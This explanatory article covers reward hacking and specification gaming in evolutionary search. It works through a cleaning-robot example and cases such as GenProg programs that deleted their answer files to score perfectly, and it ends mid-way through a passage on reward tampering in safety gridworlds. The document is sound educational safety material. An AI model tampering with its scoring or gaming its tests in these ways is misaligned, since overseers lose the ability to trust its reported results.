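# Evolutionary algorithms that learn the wrong goal, and when to stop a learning process

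## What is an evolutionary algorithm, and who guides it?

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that imitates biological evolution. It scores each candidate solution in a population, keeps some of the better ones, makes varied copies of them, and scores the copies in the same way. After many rounds, the population usually contains candidates that score far higher than any in the original population. Engineers use the method to design circuits, robot controllers, schedules and computer programs, mostly when they can recognize a good solution but don't know how to construct one.

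The population adapts to whatever the score rewards, which may differ from what the designer wanted. It keeps adapting for as long as selection continues, even after it has mastered the designer's task. A search can therefore end up optimizing for a goal that nobody chose, and someone has to decide when to end it.

### The loop

Whitley (1994), in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*, describes the classic version, the genetic algorithm, which goes back to work that John Holland published in 1975. Each candidate is a string of bits, and the program does the following:

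1. It generates an initial population of strings, usually at random.
2. It scores every string.
3. It selects, copying strings into an intermediate population in proportion to their scores. The expected number of copies is the string's score divided by the population's average, so a string that scores twice the average gets two copies.
4. It recombines. It pairs up the selected strings, cuts both members of a pair at the same random point and swaps the tails.
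5. It mutates, flipping each bit with a small probability, typically below 1%.
6. It returns to step 2 with the new strings. One pass is a generation.

The changes in steps 4 and 5 are random. *Evolutionary Computing*, an introduction to the field, treats random variation as essential, while selection may be random or deterministic. Any direction the search has therefore comes from selection, which depends on the score.

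The fitness function is the rule that gives each candidate its score. The evaluator is the thing that computes it: a piece of code, a simulator or a physical test. (Whitley reserves the word "fitness" for the score relative to the population's average, but many writers use it for the score itself.)

### Two generations by hand

Amodei, Olah and colleagues used a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate several kinds of accident in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), Lehman imagined that evolution had produced the same robot's controller, the program that turns sensor readings into movements. Suppose the designer wants a clean office and scores each controller by the number of messes it cleans.

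The evaluator is a simulated office with ten messes in it. A controller has four bits, each switching one behaviour on (1) or off (0). The first makes the robot drive towards dirt it can see. The second starts the brush on contact with dirt, and the third turns the robot away from walls. The fourth makes the robot empty its dust bin onto the floor whenever it sees no dirt. The designer included a command for emptying the bin because the robot has to empty it, but did not think to restrict the command to the dock. All the scores below are invented.

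| Generation | Candidate | Messes cleaned (score) | Score ÷ average | Copies | Messes left at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1000 | 6 | 2.00 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 0110 | 3 | 1.00 | 1 | 7 |
| 0 | 0010 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 0000 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 1110 | 8 | 1.78 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1010 | 7 | 1.56 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0100 | 2 | 0.44 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 0000 | 1 | 0.22 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 1111 | 18 | 1.80 | | 3 |
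| 2 | 1110 | 8 | 0.80 | | 2 |
| 2 | 1010 | 7 | 0.70 | | 3 |
| 2 | 1010 | 7 | 0.70 | | 3 |

In generation 0 the average score is 3. Candidate 1000 earns two copies and 0110 earns one. That leaves one place, which 0010 wins by a weighted draw against 0000. The program then pairs 1000 with 0110 and cuts after the first bit, which gives 1110 and 0000. It pairs the other copy of 1000 with 0010 and cuts after the second bit, which gives 1010 and another 0000. Finally, one mutation turns one of the two 0000s into 0100. (One flip per generation is far above the usual rate for a population this small, but it keeps the example short.)

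Generation 1 averages 4.5, and this time the draws give 1110 and 1010 two copies each. Those strings differ in a single bit, so recombination can only produce the same two strings. Any new string has to come from mutation, which happens to flip the last bit of one copy of 1110.

The result, 1111, clears eight messes as its parent did. Then, with no dirt in view, it tips out its bin, sweeps up the heap and tips it out again. By the end of the trial it has made eleven heaps and swept up ten of them, for a score of 18. It leaves the floor slightly dirtier than its parent did. In the next round of selection, 1111 will fill 1.8 of the four places on average.

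### Proxies, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

In the first two populations, the score and the number of messes left always add up to ten, so ranking by either column gives the same order. The program selected on the score (third column), although the designer cared about the number of messes left (last column). A measurable score that stands in for the intended task is called a proxy. Reward hacking is scoring high on the proxy without doing the intended task. Amodei and colleagues and Lehman both give the example of a robot that makes messes in order to clean them. The evaluator in the table has no bug, since it counted the cleaned messes correctly every time.

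A high score can't mislead anyone when the score is the goal itself. This is the case in a classroom exercise from *A Genetic Algorithm By Hand*, where four five-bit strings stand for whole numbers between 0 and 31, and the aim is to make the square of the number as large as possible. Each string's score is that square, so the string for 24 scores 576 and gets two copies, while the string for 8 scores 64 and gets none.

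Outside the classroom, a designer can seldom score the goal itself, often because doing so takes too much work. Lehman points out that an accurate fitness score for a cleaning robot might require someone to test by hand how dirty a carpet is before and after each run. It is much easier to let the robot measure how much dirt it picks up, or to have a person glance at the room. But a robot selected for collecting dirt might knock over a plant to get at the soil, and one selected for making the room look clean might hide messes under a rug. Faster computers and newer learning methods have not removed this problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour from across machine learning. It also uses the example of a household robot, which minimises visible clutter by putting things in the wrong cupboards.

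Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact condition for when a proxy is open to this, using a robot that may clean any set of rooms in a house. Write J_true(S) for the real value of cleaning the set of rooms S, and J_proxy(S) for its value under the proxy. The proxy is hackable exactly when there are two sets S₁ and S₂ such that

J_true(S₁) > J_true(S₂) and J_proxy(S₁) < J_proxy(S₂).

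If the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, then the kitchen alone is worth more than the attic and bedroom together (3 against 2.5). A proxy that counts every room as 1 ranks them the other way round (1 against 2). In the office example, the mess count likewise reverses the true ranking of 1110 and 1111. That reversal made the mess count hackable before the first generation ran, even though neither string was in the population yet.

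This condition can hold even if a search never reaches the bad member of the pair. Selecting by mess count worked at first, raising the best candidate from six messes cleaned to eight. A designer who had stopped after generation 1 would have ended up with 1110, a good cleaner. Still, the condition is easy to meet. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports, citing the same work, that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree.

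Economists know the general pattern as Goodhart's law, which Lehman quotes in its common form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Amodei and colleagues explain it as a correlation that breaks under strong optimisation. Ordinarily, a cleaning robot that uses more bleach has probably cleaned more. But if bleach consumption becomes the score, pouring bleach down the drain scores as well as mopping. The correlation held among robots that nobody had selected for using bleach. People respond to measures in the same way. Lehman recalls that when a French colonial programme in Hanoi paid for rat tails to exterminate rats, residents began farming rats, which is nearly what candidate 1111 does with dirt.

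### One loop for many kinds of candidate

None of the six steps is specific to offices. Whitley notes that usually only two main components of a genetic algorithm depend on the problem, the encoding (how a string represents a solution) and the function that evaluates it. Selection uses only the scores (TU Dresden lecture slides, 2015), so it works the same way on bit strings, lists of real numbers and the tree structures that represent programs. An engineer who wants a circuit can keep the selection code, replace the four habits with a list of components and connections, adapting mutation and recombination to the new encoding, and replace the office with a circuit simulator. In *Evolutionary Robotics*, Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016) call the approach highly general for much the same reason: a specification of the task is enough to start evolving a robot's controller or even its body.

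Artificial intelligence researchers class genetic algorithms as "weak methods", which assume little about the problem. Whitley acknowledges that a good specialised method, where one exists, may well do better. Genetic algorithms also need many evaluations. If each evaluation takes an hour, 10,000 of them take more than a year, and that covers about 50 generations of 200 strings. I suspect this is as big a reason as any that designers turn to proxies that are quick to compute.

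The loop contains no information about the task, so all of it has to come from outside, most obviously through the fitness function, but also through the evaluator, the encoding and the starting candidates. If the evaluator is a simulated office without vases or people, selection can't favor robots that avoid them. Lehman remarks that simulated worlds in evolutionary robotics nearly always contain only what the task needs. The encoding determines which candidates can exist, and without the fourth bit, no robot in the example could have tipped out its bin. The designer can also start the search with a controller that already half works instead of random candidates. If the designer wants a clean floor but doesn't build that preference into any of these four, it has no effect on what the search produces.

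### Two senses of "guided"

When people call an evolutionary search guided, they may mean that the designer has supplied a lot of knowledge about the task. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, sort fitness functions into seven classes by how much of this knowledge they contain. Functions in the top class compare a controller's outputs with known correct answers, which requires nearly complete knowledge of the task. Behavioural functions, the next class down, reward particular actions the designer believes will help. For the cleaning robot, that could mean points for starting the brush when the dirt sensor fires. Aggregate functions, at the bottom, measure only whether the robot got the job done. The classes in between are mixtures of behavioural and aggregate functions, functions that raise the difficulty in stages, and competitions between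 candidates. The mess count belongs near the bottom because it prescribes no way of cleaning.

*Beyond black-box optimization*, a review of selection in evolutionary robotics, divides such guidance into "goal refiners", which change what counts as a good solution, and "process helpers", which only help the search find one. Subtracting a point for every heap the robot makes would be a goal refiner. A rule that keeps the population varied would be a process helper, and it doesn't use any information about cleaning.

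"Guided" can also mean that somebody sets the criterion for selection. In this sense, a search that uses a crude mess count is fully guided, and so is one in which a person picks the parents by eye. Novelty search is also fully guided, even though its criterion leaves out the task, because the designer decides to reward difference and chooses how to measure it. Silva and colleagues describe novelty search with a robot in a maze, where selection rewards a candidate for ending up somewhere earlier candidates did not, whether or not that is nearer the exit.

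Selection may continue even if nobody makes that decision. Suppose each robot in an office building can copy its controller onto any robot it meets, with no scoring. Controllers that produce many copies will spread, and those might belong to the robots that loiter in corridors. Artificial life researchers study systems without an explicit objective, and in 2019 Lehman thought it unclear whether safety research designed around explicit objectives would apply to such systems.

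A process is often unguided in one of these senses but not the other, so the word "unguided" is ambiguous on its own. It may describe a search whose designer set a criterion but supplied no knowledge of the task, or a process in which whatever copies itself best persists.

### Two processes that may need stopping

The robots in the table don't learn. Each keeps its four bits throughout its trial, and only the population changes. But evolution can also produce controllers that learn. Lehman distinguishes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that changes with experience during the candidate's lifetime from one that only mutation changes. If a fifth bit gave the robot a memory, so that it returned more often to places where it had found dirt, there would be two learning processes guided by different signals. The search across generations would follow the fitness score, and the memory would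 follow the dirt found. Dirt found is also a proxy, since a robot that spills dirt by the door will find dirt there and return more often.

A robot can keep learning after the evolutionary search that produced its controller has ended. Most evolutionary robotics is what Silva and colleagues call offline. The search runs in simulation for a set number of generations, or until performance reaches some criterion, and the engineers then load the result onto real robots. Choosing a good time to stop the search is a problem in itself. If the winning controller has the memory bit, it keeps changing in the office until somebody fixes its parameters, which makes it a frozen system. If nobody does, the robot is doing continual learning, which means learning while in use.

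The reverse also happens in online evolution, where the algorithm runs on the physical robots while they work. Even if no individual robot can learn during its life, the robots' controllers next month will differ from today's.

Lehman explains that the two processes also fail differently. A robot that learns during its life may keep its habit of exploring in a new environment and damage itself. With mutation, the danger is that copies of a safe controller may be unsafe, so a robot that walks well can have a descendant that falls and breaks.

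## Why does evolution find something other than what was wanted?

For more than thirty years, real searches have gone wrong in much the same way as the fictional robot that empties its own dust bin. Researchers mostly passed on stories of unexpected results by word of mouth until Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 of them from the people who ran the experiments, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Some are pleasant surprises. The failures mostly happen because the score measures the wrong thing, the test world differs from the real one, or the score leaves out conditions the designer took for granted. A single case can involve more than one of these causes.

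### The score measures the wrong thing

In work from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Each body was made of connected blocks, and a small neural network (a program that passes sensor readings through weighted connections to produce outputs) drove the joints. The search varied bodies and networks together. Sims hoped the creatures would push themselves along with limbs or crawl like snakes. He scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds.

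The winning creatures were tall and rigid, and they fell over. A tall body starts with potential energy, which falling turns into speed. Some creatures added a somersault, which kept them moving a little longer. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so speed gained by falling from the starting pose no longer counted.

Peter Krcah later bred creatures for jumping in a different simulator. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced the kind of creature he wanted, about 15 cm tall and able to jump about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a motionless tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah therefore switched to scoring how far the block that began closest to the ground got from the ground during the trial, so that a tower would gain nothing by standing still.

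In the new results, some extremely tall creatures improved on the earlier jumps almost tenfold. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first without jumping, and the somersault swung the foot high into the air.

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving variants of it and scoring each one by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. A test that also compared the items in the output with those in the input would have caught this, but Lehman and colleagues point out that people write tests with human programmers in mind. A human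 programmer would be unlikely to submit a sorting program that discards all the numbers.

In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the ideal output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, although the programs were still broken. One variant had deleted the files, and the scoring code gave full marks when it found no file to compare with, so every variant then earned a perfect score. In a third project, the researchers capped the processor time a program could use and got programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time.

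Lehman and colleagues answer that the loophole is often simpler than the intended task. A creature that walked well would also have scored well, but walking takes limbs, joints and well-timed forces, while falling takes only a tall body. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici found a clear example when they evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They wanted to see whether the search would find a textbook design in which each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. Many of their robots instead reached the light by spinning in lopsided circles, and some backed into it.

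Analysis showed that the connection strengths that produce spinning fill an extremely large part of the search space. The textbook design needs a delicate balance and occupies a tiny part, so random changes are much more likely to land on spinning. Spinning was also the better solution, because it worked at higher motor speeds, tolerated differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often. A bias towards whatever is easy to reach is therefore harmful only when the easiest candidates to reach score well without doing the task.

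### The test world differs from the real one

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping planes as they land on an aircraft carrier. The landing plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software decides how much braking pressure to put on the drums. Feldt wanted a quick, smooth stop, and his score sensibly rewarded low mechanical stress on the plane, the hook, the cable and the pilot.

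Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, and they even worked for heavy bombers. He found this suspicious and looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm. He found none, so he checked the physics simulator. The winning controllers applied an enormous force when the hook caught the cable. The number was too large for the computer to store, so it rolled over, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero, which meant zero stress and a perfect score. On a real ship, the same controller would have applied the enormous force to the plane.

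Test items can also appear in a different order than they would in the real world. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learned, during their own lifetimes, which foods were poisonous. They reshuffled the foods' edibility every generation so that evolution could not build the answers in. The best networks had almost no connections, and most of their sensor input had no effect on them. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get everything right by reversing its last reward, without identifying the item in front of it.

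Testing on real hardware removes the simulator's errors, but the hardware has quirks of its own. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved settings for a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells and wiring a computer can reconfigure. He used a corner of 10 × 10 cells, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy for a circuit with a clock, or with components that charge up at a known rate, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task impossible. A cell passes a signal on in a few nanoseconds, and the tones' periods are about 100,000 times longer.

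Each generation had 50 circuits. Every circuit ran on the real chip while a tone generator played it ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage over tone t to give a reading i_t, and the score was

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of i_t over the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (sum of i_t over the 10 kHz tones) |

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed greatly between the two tones. Thompson made the constants k₁ and k₂ slightly different so that a circuit that merely connected its input to its output would score zero. When the constants were equal, small measurement effects raised the scores of these useless circuits, and the search got stuck on them.

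The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By about generation 4100, the best one switched cleanly between the two voltages. Thompson stopped at generation 5000, after two to three weeks, and analysed the best circuit to find which cells it needed. He fixed the outputs of cells to constant values, undoing any change that hurt performance, until he had the largest set of cells he could fix without affecting the circuit. The other 32 cells did affect performance, though some of them had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of these severely degraded the circuit, even though no other cell used its output. Thompson suggested that such cells influence their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

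Thompson also changed the temperature. During evolution the chip had been at about 31 ± 5 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. The output for the 10 kHz tone began to flicker when he warmed the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb. The output for the 1 kHz tone also began to flicker when he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5 °C. The circuit had no time reference except the behaviour of its own components, which varies with temperature.

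This circuit did what its designer asked, so it isn't a case of reward hacking. It had adapted to one patch of silicon at one range of temperatures because candidates had been scored only under those conditions. How closely it had adapted to that particular chip is less certain than the usual retelling suggests. Lehman and colleagues write that it exploited manufacturing peculiarities of the individual chip. In the 1996 paper, Thompson predicted that the circuit would fail on another chip, but he tested the final population only on a different corner of the same one. The previous winner lost about 7% of its score there, while another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. A hundred more generations restored perfect performance. As a remedy, he proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages.

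Paul Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator shows the test world and the score failing together. As Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe it, the goal was a steady 25 kHz signal from ten transistors, without the capacitors that normally set an oscillator's timing. The transistors sat on a board of programmable switches, and the search decided which connections to close. For each circuit, the equipment took 20 readings at intervals of 100 microseconds, or two milliseconds in all, and the score was

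fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a otherwise

Here a is the average amplitude of the output, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies in the sample, f_target the 25 kHz goal and k a constant. The long term in the formula is largest when the frequency is steady and on target. The formula includes amplitude because a network of transistors almost never starts oscillating by chance. Layzell rewarded only oscillation in preliminary runs, and they failed. So he rewarded any output, even noise, to give the search something to start from.

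Ten of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator. Some other circuits had high scores, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. These circuits were radio receivers that used tracks on the printed circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from computers in the laboratory. Those signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to score well. Layzell had set the 60 Hz threshold so that hum from the mains supply, which is 50 Hz in Britain, would not count as oscillation, but he had not thought of the computers.

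The amplitude term rewarded amplifiers, and the room contained a signal to amplify. Without either one, evolution would probably not have produced a radio. Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. One stopped working when somebody unplugged the oscilloscope measuring it, because it had been using the oscilloscope as a path to 0 volts. Some oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected from the mains. Swapping the transistors in the successful oscillators for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

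Bird and Layzell argue that this radio could not have evolved in a simulation, because a simulation contains only the influences its programmer puts in. Nobody would have thought to include radio waves from the office computers. A designer who moves from simulation to hardware therefore avoids the simulator's coding errors but exposes the evolving circuits to every physical influence in the laboratory.

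### The score leaves out what the designer took for granted

Christian Gagné and colleagues used evolution to design a system of lenses. The result was twice as good as two families of designs that another optimisation method had identified as probably the best possible. It met the formal specification, but one of the lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which the specification did not rule out.

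William Punch and a group of physicists had a similar experience when they searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to discover a new structure like the football-shaped buckyball. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search found a very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point in space, which a physicist would not normally think to forbid.

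An expert can dismiss such results at a glance because they are useless. It is harder to spot a candidate that does its job but causes damage along the way. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman uses the example of a robot that breaks an expensive vase on the way to its destination. This is a side effect rather than reward hacking, because the robot does complete its task. If the score counts only arrivals, breaking the vase carries no penalty, and a route through the vase beats a slightly longer route around it. Testing in a bare simulated room won't reveal the problem. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but would then have to do the same for every other object worth protecting. People know which things in a room are fragile or valuable without being told, but Lehman considers it unrealistic to list them all for the robot.

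Side effects are one of five kinds of accident that Amodei and colleagues identified in machine learning generally. Lehman later translated all five into evolutionary terms. The examples in the first four rows of the table are his.

| Problem | What it means in an evolutionary search | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side effects | The score describes the goal correctly but doesn't penalise harm to other things | A robot breaks a vase on its way |
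| Reward hacking | A candidate gets a high score without achieving the goal | Sims's creatures fall instead of walking |
| Scalable oversight | Accurate scoring costs too much to steer the whole search, so a cheap score does most of the work | A robot hides messes from a person who only glances at the room |
| Safe exploration | Trying out new candidates causes damage, even if the score is right | A mutated copy of a good walking controller falls and breaks the robot |
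| Distributional shift | The finished system meets situations that the search never tested | Thompson's circuit flickers at 43 °C |

Lehman adds that robotics experiments often test a controller only in the situations it evolved in. Its behaviour elsewhere is then largely unknown. Thompson discovered how his circuit failed by deliberately testing it with a light bulb.

### The right score on the wrong unit

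For most of the twentieth century, breeders improved laying hens by selecting those that laid the most eggs, and they judged cockerels by their daughters. This measure seemed reasonable because egg farms earn their money from eggs. But the hens lived in groups, where a hen can lay more eggs than the others by dominating them. *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (Yudkowsky, 2007) reports that the highly productive hens bred this way needed clipped beaks or individual cages because they otherwise pecked each other to death.

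Suppose, using invented numbers, that four peaceful hens share a cage and each lays six eggs a week, for a total of 24. Replace one with a bully whose pecking raises her own output by one egg and lowers each of the others' by two. She lays seven, the others lay four each, and the cage total falls to 19. A breeder who compares individual hens will choose the bully. Once all four hens are bullies, each gains one egg and loses six, leaving one egg per hen and four for the cage. Selection on individuals cannot penalise this side effect, because a hen's pecking lowers only the other hens' scores.

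The geneticist William Muir still selected for eggs, but he bred from all the hens in the best groups instead of from the best individual hens. According to Yudkowsky, six generations of this raised average survival from 160 days to 348, and egg mass per bird from 5.3 kg to 13.3 kg. At 58 weeks of age, 20% of the selected line had died, compared with 54% of a control group and 89% of a commercial line with unclipped beaks.

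Dividing egg mass by days survived gives about 33 grams a day before and 38 grams a day after. Most of the extra egg mass came from hens living longer, and only a little from faster laying. This fits the explanation that the old method selected for hens that killed each other.

These figures come second-hand from a blog post. A reader commenting on it objected that the experiment was designed to produce the effect, and that hens are unusual because they are packed into such small cages. Breeders of cattle and wheat mostly ignore effects on neighbours, and their yields still rise every year. Yudkowsky himself notes that American milk output per cow doubled between 1905 and 1965 and has doubled again since. The lesson still holds where candidates can harm each other, but selecting individuals works well when one candidate's gain does little harm to the others, as when each robot has a simulated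 office to itself. If several robots share an office, scoring each one separately could favour a robot that blocks the others' way to the dirt, while scoring the whole office would not.

### Are these just ordinary bugs?

Most of these cases could be called ordinary bugs, in which somebody wrote a careless test or an imprecise simulator, then noticed the problem and fixed it. Many were fixed. The swimmers in Sims's early experiments reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, because errors in the simulator's arithmetic built up when things moved fast. After he patched this and a similar flaw, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. GenProg's users changed the scoring or banned certain program behaviours, and eventually got working repairs in every case, while Ellefsen's group only had to shuffle the order of the food.

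Other patches opened new loopholes. Krcah's second score excluded towers but allowed the somersaulting poles. The physicists working with Punch changed their model so that atoms could not occupy the same point, but the next run violated a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration. In the digital-evolution system Avida, the organisms that survived a filter meant to hold back fast replicators behaved differently when tested. AlphaEvolve, a newer Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes the mutations, has also found exploits.

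An exploit also has to be noticed before it can be fixed. Most bugs make a program perform worse, but an exploit raises the score, so a designer who looks only at the numbers will take it for progress. Krcah had to watch his creatures to notice the problem, and Layzell needed an oscilloscope. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look regularly at what their simulated solutions do. A suspicious result can also be correct. Babak Hodjat's system once produced solutions to a signal-routing problem that seemed to have too few rules to work. He and his colleagues tested one on every possible input, expecting to find an error in the scoring, but it passed. It relied on the order in which the software evaluated its rules.

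A long search also finds flaws that almost nobody would otherwise meet, even in a simulator like Sims's that handled ordinary motion well. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the decades-old Atari game Q*bert, and it found an unknown bug that raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Suppose that one random design in 10,000 triggers a flaw in a simulator. An engineer who tries 20 designs by hand has about a 0.2% chance of meeting it. A run the size of Thompson's makes 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 evaluations, which would trigger the flaw about 25 times if every candidate were a fresh random draw. If the flaw raises the score, it only has to be triggered once, because selection then copies the candidate that triggered it.

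The word "bug" doesn't fit every case either. The breeders counted their eggs correctly, and the 20-metre lens met its specification. Fixing those problems meant changing what the designer had asked for, and checking the code would not have revealed that.

Even when a flaw in the score is easy to fix, it can hurt someone before it is fixed. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman describes repeated patching as the normal way of dealing with reward hacking, and in simulation this takes little besides time. But if evolution takes place on a robot that works among people, even the early versions of the score have to be good enough to prevent harm. So the objection is mostly right about simulated experiments with an attentive researcher, but much weaker where a failure is dangerous or hard to see.

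### How common are these failures?

Nobody knows how often a search goes wrong in these ways. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published a selection they call "greatest hits". They conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, and the variety of the stories makes that plausible. But the collection can't give a failure rate, because a call for surprising stories doesn't bring in reports of uneventful runs. They suggest surveying researchers as a next step.

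There is also a bias in the other direction, since Lehman notes that reward hacking usually turns up while researchers are still debugging an experiment, and that they often leave it out of the published paper. The individual experiments give little information about how often it happens. Krcah's towers appeared "occasionally". Bird and Layzell report that ten of 20 runs reached the target, but not how many of the other ten produced radios.

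## Does more guidance keep the search on its task?

A designer whose search keeps finding exploits can build more knowledge of the task into it. Sims and Krcah did this by changing what the score measured. A designer can also leave the score alone and specify which kinds of behaviour the search should keep apart, so that a good solution doesn't compete with a cheat that outscores it. In experiments on two small tasks where cheating raises the score, this preserved legitimate solutions that selection by score discarded, but it worked reliably only when the designer measured the right things about each candidate.

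### Selection by score alone

The search that produced the heap-making cleaning robot selected by score alone, and it exploited a flaw in the score. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that even a flawless score can lead a search to a dead end. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, the person must first push their fingers together, but a score that measured how far apart the fingers were would penalise that move. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when following the score is unlikely to lead to the goal in a reasonable time.

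Some researchers deal with deception by adding guidance. They split a hard task into a series of easier ones and give each its own score. The designer must then know the intermediate steps in advance, which may be impossible for ambitious goals.

### Selection by novelty alone

Novelty search, which rewards candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones, needs a behaviour descriptor, a list of measurements by which the search tells different behaviours apart. For a robot in a maze, the descriptor could be the two coordinates of the place where it ends up. The novelty of a candidate x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

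ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour among the current population and an archive of past candidates, as *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* explains. A behaviour therefore loses its novelty once the archive contains several examples of it.

Suppose k is 2, and four robots finish at (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (6, 1). The robot at (1, 1) has two neighbours at distance 1, so its novelty is 1. The robot at (6, 1) has neighbours at distances 4 and 5, so its novelty is 4.5. Selection favours the robot at (6, 1), even if the exit is in the opposite direction.

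Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search, which rewards new behaviour, solved a deceptive maze in significantly fewer evaluations than a search that rewarded progress towards the goal. It also evolved two-legged walkers that went significantly further than those from the goal-based search. In a maze, a robot selected for getting closer to the exit can get stuck behind a wall, whereas one selected for reaching new places eventually has to go round it.

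They warn that novelty search is "not a panacea", and it has trouble when there are too many ways to behave. If the maze has no outer walls, for example, a robot can keep doing something new by driving further away. *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (2020) describes the problem more generally. In a large space of behaviours, novelty search can produce new outcomes endlessly, but few of them are relevant to the task. Novelty search doesn't reward high scores, so neither exploits nor competent solutions gain an advantage from them.

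### Keeping the best candidate of each kind

Quality diversity combines the two approaches. It uses a descriptor to separate kinds of behaviour and a score to choose among candidates of the same kind. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, illustrate with a search for fast robots. The designer chooses a score (speed) and some features of interest (height, weight and energy used per metre), then divides each feature into ranges. The combinations of ranges form a grid, in which one cell might hold tall, heavy, efficient robots and another short, light, inefficient ones. The algorithm then does the following:

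1. It generates some random candidates and measures the score and features of each.
2. It puts each candidate in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps only the one with the highest score.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a varied copy of the candidate there.
4. It measures the copy's score and features, which may put it in a different cell from its parent.
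5. It stores the copy if the matching cell is empty or the copy outscores the current occupant, who is then discarded. Otherwise it discards the copy.
6. It returns to step 3 until it runs out of time or computation, or until the grid meets some condition, such as having a certain share of its cells filled.

Some cells may stay empty because the search never finds a candidate for them, or because a robot of that height and weight is physically impossible. The result is a map of the best candidate found in each filled cell. Mouret and Clune reported that MAP-Elites also tended to find a better overall winner than other methods, though they described their data as preliminary. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a page from the French computing laboratory LORIA, lists newer systems that use MAP-Elites, including AlphaEvolve and Meta's search for adversarial prompts for its language model Llama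 3.

In the cleaning-robot example, a grid could protect a good candidate from an exploit, depending on the descriptor, though the score would still be wrong. Candidate 1110 made no heaps, and its descendant 1111 outscored it by making them. If the descriptor is the number of heaps a robot makes, the two fall into different cells and both survive. If it is the number of turns a robot makes at a wall, they may fall into the same cell, and then 1111 replaces 1110.

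### A test with two ways to cheat

The clearest evidence comes from *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation* (Nilsen, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Oslo. Reward tampering is a form of reward hacking in which a system changes the process that computes its reward, or the inputs to that process. The GenProg variant that deleted the files of correct answers did something similar.

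Nilsen used two gridworlds that DeepMind had published for research on AI safety. A gridworld is a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time, here for 100 steps. Each gridworld computes two scores. Fitness is the reward the agent collects, and the algorithms select on it. The safety score measures how well the agent does the intended task, and neither the agent nor the algorithms can access it.

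In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the agent is supposed to push a diamond into a goal area. At each step, it earns 1 point if the diamond is there and loses 1 point for each of the three rocks that is there. The board also has two switches the agent can step on. One reverses the reward for rocks, and the other reverses the reward for diamonds.

An agent that pushes in only the diamond earns 1 point per step on both scores. An agent that reverses the reward for rocks and pushes in everything earns 1 + 3 = 4 points of fitness per step, but its safety score changes by 1 − 3 = −2. The best possible fitness over a whole trial is 300. The intended behaviour earns 93, since the agent needs a few steps to move the diamond.

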